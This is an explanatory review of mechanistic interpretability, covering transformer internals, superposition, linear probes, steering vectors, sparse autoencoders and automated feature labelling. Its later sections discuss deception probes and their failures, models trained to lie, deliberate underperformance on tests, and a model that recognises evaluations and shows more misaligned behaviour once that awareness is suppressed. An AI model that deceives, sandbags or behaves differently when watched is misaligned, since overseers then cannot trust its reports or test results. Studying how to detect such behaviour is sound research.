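# Connecting a language model's internals to human concepts, and how far AI systems can automate the work

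## What is inside a language model, and what it means to match it with a concept

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Chat assistants and AI agents produce their text by repeating this step. Engineers choose the network's layout and the training procedure. Training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the output, without recording what any of them means. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the calculations inside the network rather than the text going in and out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this branch in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether such knowledge makes models safer in practice.

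People usually ask about a model in terms of concepts, such as whether it holds the information that the user is Russian or that the conversation is a test. Inside the network there are only lists of numbers. Researchers have to find which numbers, if any, correspond to which concept, and defining "correspond" is about as hard as the search.

### One sentence through the network

A standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny next to current ones. The test sentences were generated from 15 templates and a list of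 100 English first names. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because single-word answers are easy to score and the templates vary in controlled ways.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Processing starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of "camembert", which might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, counting the comma. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 768 in GPT-2 small) and adds a second vector that encodes the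 token's position in the text.

From here on each position has one running vector, the residual stream. In the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its result back to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each consists of an attention part followed by a part with the name multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

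new stream = old stream + attention(old stream) + MLP(old stream + attention(old stream))

The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added, so a researcher can examine how much each part contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. Without them, the vector at the final "to" would depend only on the word "to" and its position. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. To score the earlier "Mary" for the final "to", it multiplies the query at "to" with the key at "Mary", entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. It computes a score this way for every position up to and including "to", then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the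 stream at "to". GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector at that position by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each number through a function that maps negative values to roughly zero. Each entry in this list is one neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as firing when its value is positive. A second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the stream's length.

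After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and an exponential function turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's and found an average difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Newer models change the parts but keep the stream that every part adds to. In DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, for instance, each layer has many MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them.

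### Weights and activations

The matrices in this account consist of weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. The vectors are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. The interpretability researcher Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens the weights to a compiled computer program that runs but whose readable source code is missing. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the comparison to activations, likening them to the program's state while it runs.

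Findings from activations describe the inputs that produced them and may not hold for other inputs. The weights determine the output for every input, so a full understanding of them would cover every case, but they are much harder to interpret. Activations are also hard to interpret, because there are many of them and none is labeled. For the 14 tokens of the example, GPT-2 small computes around 129,000 numbers in the stream, counting one vector per position after each layer, and around 516,000 neuron values.

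### Why concepts and neurons do not line up

Some neurons in a language model stand for a single concept, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Giving each neuron a single concept as its label would therefore leave out much of what many neurons respond to.

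A single concept can also be spread over many neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes how a language model detects the phrase "social security". Several neurons respond to it, but each also responds to other word pairs, some more strongly. Those other pairs differ from neuron to neuron, so the neurons' combined activation is high only for "social security". Anyone who looked at only one of these neurons would mislabel it.

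One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction or unit in the activations that a researcher proposes as the counterpart of one concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

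Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours, and at about −0.81 on the two directions further off. A function that sets negative and small positive values to zero removes these false readings. But if two features are active at once and an inactive one lies between them, its false reading doubles to about 0.62, and the function may not remove it. Superposition is worthwhile only when features are rare enough that this seldom happens, which seems true of most concepts in text.

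A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives an exponential capacity even when every feature must be readable with simple linear operations. Researchers dispute how much real language models depend on superposition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a description as features extracted with special tools.

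### Three hypotheses about how information is encoded

Where to look for a concept depends on what form it takes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out three positions on what that form is.

The privileged basis hypothesis is that individual neurons carry information, because the MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special axes of the space. The evidence is mostly indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no such axes, because rotating all its vectors and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's output unchanged. A single number in the stream, such as the 300th, therefore has no meaning on its own.

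According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, which may involve any number of neurons. An activation *h* is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where *a*₁ is how strongly the first feature is active. In a famous early example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Most practical tools assume some version of the hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false as it stands, since several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and success with one concept in one layer of one model is little evidence about other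 cases.

Even the wording of a concept can determine whether researchers find it in a model. Lee and colleagues describe the case of OthelloGPT, a small model of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy when identifying stones as black or white, but 99% when identifying them as "my stone" or "your stone". The information was already there in linear form, but the researchers had not tried the description that matched it.

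The non-linear representation hypothesis allows information to take any form, including curved or tangled ones. The argument for it is that networks compute non-linear functions, so what they store need not be linear. Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the definition. The circle of weekdays lies in a flat plane, so it is not linear if each concept must be a single direction, but it is if a concept can have several dimensions. A problem with allowing any form is that a flexible enough decoder can find almost anything.

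### Present, used, or part of an algorithm

"The model represents the repeated name" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present. Suppose someone trains a probe, a small classifier, on the activations at the second "John", and it correctly predicts whether the name at that position has occurred before. This shows only that the activations contain that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Real networks can also contain information they don't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could recover the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet replacing those vectors no longer affected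 the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although a probe could recover little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a probe that separates truthful from deceptive answers. Many of the features with the most weight in the probe had little effect on the model's answers.

To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes. Wang and colleagues did this with four attention heads from a larger circuit they had traced. They ran the model on sentences like the one about Mary and John, but replaced these heads' output with what the heads compute when Mary is the giver. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Millière and Buckner, drawing on the philosophy of representation,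 also require that a genuine representation be able to be wrong. The swap meets this requirement because the text repeats John, but the activations carry the signal for a repeated Mary, and the output follows the activations.

The signal the heads carry is better described as the position where the repeated name first appeared than as the name itself, though both descriptions are partly right. Inverting only the information about which name was repeated left the difference at 1.77, still in Mary's favour. Inverting only the information about where that name first appeared brought it to −0.99, in John's favour.

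Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* what this type of experiment can and cannot show, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about the prompts and changes tested. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold when someone tricks the model in a new way.

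The strongest claim is that the model carries out a stated algorithm. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed one with three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. To support this claim, every intermediate quantity in the algorithm needs a counterpart in the activations, and changing the counterpart must affect the output just as changing the quantity would. The swap of the four heads meets this requirement for one quantity, the repeated name. Changing that name to Mary makes the algorithm output John, and the swap made the model do the same.

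An algorithm also implies predictions about unusual inputs. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" is inserted in the middle, both names occur twice, and the algorithm has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name first 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead. This supports the algorithm, because the model made more errors where the algorithm fails. But the model still got more than three quarters of the sentences with both names repeated right, which the three steps cannot explain, so they describe only part of what the model does.

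### From the concept down, and from the internals up

Researchers can start from the concept or from the model's internals. Starting from the concept, they choose a property, such as "this name has occurred before", write sentences with and without it, and look for a difference in the activations. The result is in terms they already understand, but they find only what they thought to look for, and OthelloGPT shows that they can easily ask a slightly wrong question.

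Researchers who start from the internals pick a neuron, an attention head or a learned feature, gather the texts on which it is most active, and describe what those texts have in common. Feldhus and Kopf give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical descriptions. People used to write these descriptions, but language models now write most of them. This method can find things nobody was looking for, but the description is a guess from examples and tends to be too broad.

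Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They had the three-step algorithm as a guide, but they worked backwards from the output, found which heads affected it, and named the heads only after studying them. Combining the approaches assumes that the model's concepts have human names. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, and by that definition a model may well have concepts that people have no word for. A search that starts from words will miss these concepts, and a researcher who starts from the model's internals will label them with the closest existing word.

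## Finding a concept the researcher can already name

Researchers who start from a concept usually look for it with a probe. For example, they might look for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. If they found one, a monitor could compare what the model writes with what its activations represent as true. Truth is a good concept for illustrating the procedure because early probes for it failed in a simple way that is easy to check.

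### From a definition to a direction

The researcher first needs a rule for labelling cases. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that defining even one concept precisely enough to produce good data can take a lot of human effort. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, defined truth narrowly as the factual accuracy of simple, uncontroversial statements, such as the false statement "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They distinguished it from related ideas such as answering a question correctly or complying with an instruction.

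The researcher next needs contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. For example, "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" differ by one word, but only the first is true. Concepts about behaviour need another design. For deception, a common method gives the model the same half-finished reply twice, such as "The blue whale is the...", once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the words of the reply are identical, the probe has to work from the effect of the instruction.

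The wording of such a pair strongly affects how well the probe performs. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on a 9-billion-parameter model, varying the instructions, the facts in the replies, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. They compared only three layers, all in the middle or later part of the network, so the small figure for layers doesn't show that any layer would work.

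The researcher also has to choose a token position. Attention carries information only forwards, so activations before the end of a statement can't encode whether the whole statement is true. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found the relevant activations at the statement's last word and at the full stop after it. They used the full stop because the largest differences between activations at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

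To choose a layer, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, divided the variance between the groups of true and false statements by the variance within each group and took the layer where this ratio was highest. In Llama-3.1-8B, that was layer 12. In the older Llama-2-7B, the ratio had a clear peak only for statements about Spanish translations.

The researcher then runs the model on every input, saves the residual-stream vector *h* at the chosen place, and fits a classifier. A linear probe computes

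*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *w*·*h* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and *p* is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Logistic regression finds the direction *w*, along with *b*, by minimising the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], where *y* is 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones.

The difference of means needs no training. It is the average activation of the positive group minus that of the negative group:

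*d* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

A new activation gets the score *d*·*h*. A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two means.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with true statements averaging (2, 1) and false ones (0, 1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives *d* = (2, 0). The midpoint between the averages is (1, 1), which scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. A new activation (1.5, 3) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 = 3, which is above 2, so the rule classifies the statement as true. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

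Logistic regression can give a different answer for groups with the same means. Suppose the activations also vary with the length of the statement, along the direction (1, 1). The true statements lie on a diagonal line through (2, 1) and the false ones on a parallel line through (0, 1). The boundary with the widest gap runs midway between these lines, and the direction perpendicular to it is (1, −1). Along that direction, the midpoint between the means scores 0 and the activation (1.5, 3) scores −1.5, so the same statement now counts as false.

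Logistic regression sorts these data better because it corrects for length, but its direction describes truth poorly. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), to the average false activation gives the average true one, while adding the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), also changes the length feature. Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression and offer a correction for the difference of means. It scores an activation *h* as *d*·Σ⁻¹*h*, where *d* is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups. The correction suits new data of the same kind as the training data. In their experiments, the plain difference of means generalised about as well as other methods, and its directions had more influence on the model's output.

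Sharkey and colleagues also count concept activation vectors as a form of probing. The term comes from work on image models, where researchers take the direction from a linear classifier and measure how moving along it affects the predicted class.

The last step is to test the probe on a different kind of data. For example, a truth probe trained on statements about cities can be tested on statements about translations. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the cases backwards.

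### How an accurate probe can mislead

Levinstein and Herrmann tested early truth probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained, and found that the probes misclassified negated versions of statements from their own training data. A probe that detects truth should classify those negations correctly, so the errors suggest that the probes had learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth.

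Marks and Tegmark's figures suggest that a probe meant to detect truth could instead be detecting which words tend to appear together. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the sentence false. A probe that detects only the association between Paris and France would do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones. Training on statements together with their negations removes much of this problem, because the association then gives the wrong answer half the time.

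Bao and colleagues later argued that the problem was more with the models than with the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with its instruction-tuned version. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is better than chance, but the trend fits what Marks and Tegmark saw. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in LLaMA-2-70B they shared one direction. Another remedy is to fit two dimensions, so that truth and the presence of a negation don't have to share one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe of this kind in its comparison.

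More capable models don't remove the underlying difficulty, which is in the probe's training data. If two properties always occur together in that data, it doesn't determine which one the probe picks up. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case where the examples come only from contexts in which the model gives the answer it was told to give, so a probe cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. The probe can then fail even though a linear classifier could still read the truth from the model's internals.

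A probe can also be strong enough to work out the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, using ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept it wherever the word occurred. Since the random labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising words. They then defined

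selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have memorised most of the real task. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

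Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second was more selective, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may reflect only that word identity is easier to read there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to this reasoning. Its method, which reads properties out by prompting, reached 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, though other tests in the same work suggested otherwise. The representation may still matter even when the labels are random. If the probe alone were responsible for the control score, it should be able to learn the labels from any representation. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

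Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

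A different check replaces the model's weights with random ones. When Bao and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about classes of animals, the AUROC of their four kinds of probe fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. One of the four was a small neural network, so even a non-linear probe couldn't construct the distinction without what the model had learned in training.

Even when a probe passes all these controls, the model may not use the information the probe finds, as with the object count in the image models' last layer. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis about which activations matter, then testing it by changing those activations.

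### Steering with the same direction

The simplest such change is to add the direction back in while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the concept. Researchers call *d* a steering vector when they use it this way.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

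That result is good evidence that the clean score depended partly on the model recognising the test. The rate in ordinary use may still differ from 8%, because the vector only partly suppressed the awareness and may have disturbed other things, as (1, −1) changed length along with truth in the two-dimensional example. A random vector of the same magnitude is a useful comparison, because if it changes the behaviour as much, the effect has little to do with the concept.

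A failed attempt at steering is also hard to interpret. The model may use the concept at another layer, or have a second copy that the added vector doesn't affect. The best direction for detecting a concept may also be a poor one for controlling it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found this for deception. It cites a similar result from other work, in which the direction for whether a model recognises a subject was at right angles to the direction for whether it refuses to answer questions about that subject.

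### AxBench: detection and steering side by side

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured both uses on 500 concepts, at two layers in each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The concepts came from published descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn a long list of features without labels. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them written by a language model to contain the concept. The roughly 72 test examples per concept included hard cases, such as a relevant word used in an unrelated sense.

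In the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at each of 14 steering strengths. Half the instructions were used to choose the best strength and the other half to test it. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

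| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both uses) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature as originally labelled | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

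The difference of means and the linear probe were equally good at detection, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Plain prompting beat every steering method by a wide margin. Increasing the steering strength made the model follow its instructions less well, whichever method supplied the vector.

A classifier that used only word counts, and not the model's internals, scored within 0.03 of the best probe on AxBench, so many of these concepts must be recognisable from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE descriptions lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. High detection scores on AxBench are therefore weak evidence that a method can detect concepts such as deception.

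SAEs did poorly partly because of how their features were chosen and labelled. Choosing features with the training examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but didn't help steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled features with a more elaborate supervised procedure and came close to the LoRA result on steering. Prompting also has an advantage on AxBench, because it is easy to ask a model to bring up a subject. The benchmark has no tasks where prompting is harder, such as getting a model to stop noticing that it is in a test.

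### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

A probe for deception has to work on lies that nobody has labelled, from models that may have learned to lie in ways its training data don't include. Probes often do very well on data similar to what they were trained on. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90% accuracy in the larger reasoning models they tested, although probes on 1.5-billion-parameter models did no better than chance. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded deception, depending on the model. With that many directions, a probe may learn one that works only on its training data.

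Natarajan and colleagues evaluated probes on ten test sets, and the probes scored much higher when they had been trained on examples from the same set. Those probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. A standard probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.689, and it scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it knows. The best single replacement for that probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test results, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of performance on new data.

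In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a deception probe does worse on new data because the activations lack the information or because the probe picked the wrong direction. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 for the model's written reports about the trading, and 0.606 for deliberately poor performance on tests. They then trained new probes on those three datasets, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and these scored between 0.87 and 0.95. So the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, in directions the original probe could have used.

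A language model then described each of the 100 directions and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. Restricting the probe to the 19 highest-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.

Some of the wrong directions have names. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a default assistant. In the easier test, true answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt and false ones the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder one, both answers followed the character's prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer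 broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. For Llama 3.3 70B, some of the AUROCs were:

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
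| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column suggests that the earlier probes were partly detecting obedience. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, and labelled the answers by their truth. Truth and obedience no longer always coincide in this training data, so the perfect score in the last column is expected. The 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, since the training data contained no such characters. Obedience cannot be the whole explanation, though, because two of the earlier probes did badly on the formatting test and still scored well on the characters. With a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but 0.171 on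 the characters.

In all of these cases, a prompt led the model to lie. A model that lies because of its training is more worrying, but it is uncertain whether its false statements should be labelled as lies. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may now treat that as true, or may only have learned to produce the sentence. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

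They therefore trained 13 models of their own whose written reasoning reveals the belief. One reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine forms when translating into French, but says it has no information when the user asks. On prompted lies, across 31 models, their detectors improved as the models became more capable. On the trained liars, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did worse. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where chance is 0.50. A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the trained liars were selected for showing their belief in that reasoning.

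Cooney and colleagues also rechecked a well-known 2025 result by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney's team found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2%.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more favourable to probes, reporting that they detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model does not put into words. It also suggests that more flexible designs, such as probes that learn which token positions to weight, might help detect deception that takes many forms. Google DeepMind's team had hoped that probes built from a few SAE features would carry over better to new data, but found that they mostly did not. Flexible probes bring back the problem that Hewitt and Liang measured, so they need stricter controls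 as well as more varied training data.

For now, a deception probe is more useful for choosing which conversations to examine closely than for clearing a model of suspicion. A moderately accurate probe can help investigators choose conversations when they combine it with other evidence. Clearing a model would require a claim such as "this model does not believe it has that goal, with at least 95% probability", and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support such a claim.

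## Finding concepts nobody listed in advance

A probe finds only concepts that somebody has already defined. To learn what else a model represents, researchers divide its activations into units small enough to describe, then label each unit. The units can be the model's own neurons or features that a second network learns, and researchers disagree about which to use. Either way, there are far too many for people to label, so language models write the labels and usually grade them too.

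### Neurons or learned features

The second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the standard form. An encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths, *a*, and a decoder turns that list back into *ĥ*, an approximation of the activation:

*a* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Da* + *c*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c*. Each row of *E*, with its entry in *b*, works like a linear probe that scores the activation for one feature. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, which switches the feature off. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, so the second line expands to *ĥ* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*. This sum has the form that the linear representation hypothesis predicts, with directions learned in training rather than chosen by people.

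To train the SAE, researchers run the model on a large body of text, save the activations, and minimise

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so the features have to account for what is in the activation. The second term penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves a few to reconstruct the activation. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The columns of *D* have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise the SAE could double the length of every column and halve every feature's strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

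Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 1). Features pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct it with strengths 2 and 1, a total of 3. A single feature pointing along (0.89, 0.45) can reconstruct it with a strength of 2.24, so the penalty favours the single feature if this combination is common in the data. That is the right result if (2, 1) stands for one concept, but if the first direction means "red" and the second "square", the SAE has learned "red square" and may have lost the two simpler concepts. Researchers call this feature composition. A related problem is absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

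The penalty also makes active features too weak. If one feature could reconstruct an activation perfectly at strength *r*, the loss (*r* − *a*)² + *λa* is smallest when the feature's actual strength *a* is *r* − *λ*/2. Many newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* highest-scoring features for each activation. An SAE for GPT-2 small with 64 features for every number in the activation would have 49,152 features, and with *k* = 32, at most 32 of them would be active at a time.

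The researcher chooses how many features an SAE has, so two researchers can get different lists of concepts from the same model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 131,000. In 10 million tokens of web text, around 10% of the features in the smaller SAE fired fewer than 200 times, compared with 30% in the larger. They suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

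Researchers can study neurons without training a second network or choosing a length. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. It therefore has a strength and a direction, like an SAE feature. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers it computes from the stream, so it can be strongly positive or negative. The two signs can have different meanings, so researchers call each one a pole and label it separately.

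People usually argue against using neurons as units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. That judgment depends partly on how good the neurons' labels are.

### Having a language model write the labels

The standard labelling method comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 the text excerpts that activated a neuron most and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction.

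EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, turned the method into an open-source pipeline, which Paulo and colleagues describe. The pipeline runs the model on 10 million tokens of web text and records where each SAE feature fires. For each feature, it then selects 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, highlights the tokens on which the feature fired, and lists how strongly it fired on each. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the excerpts and writes a label for the feature. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

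One feature fired in "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

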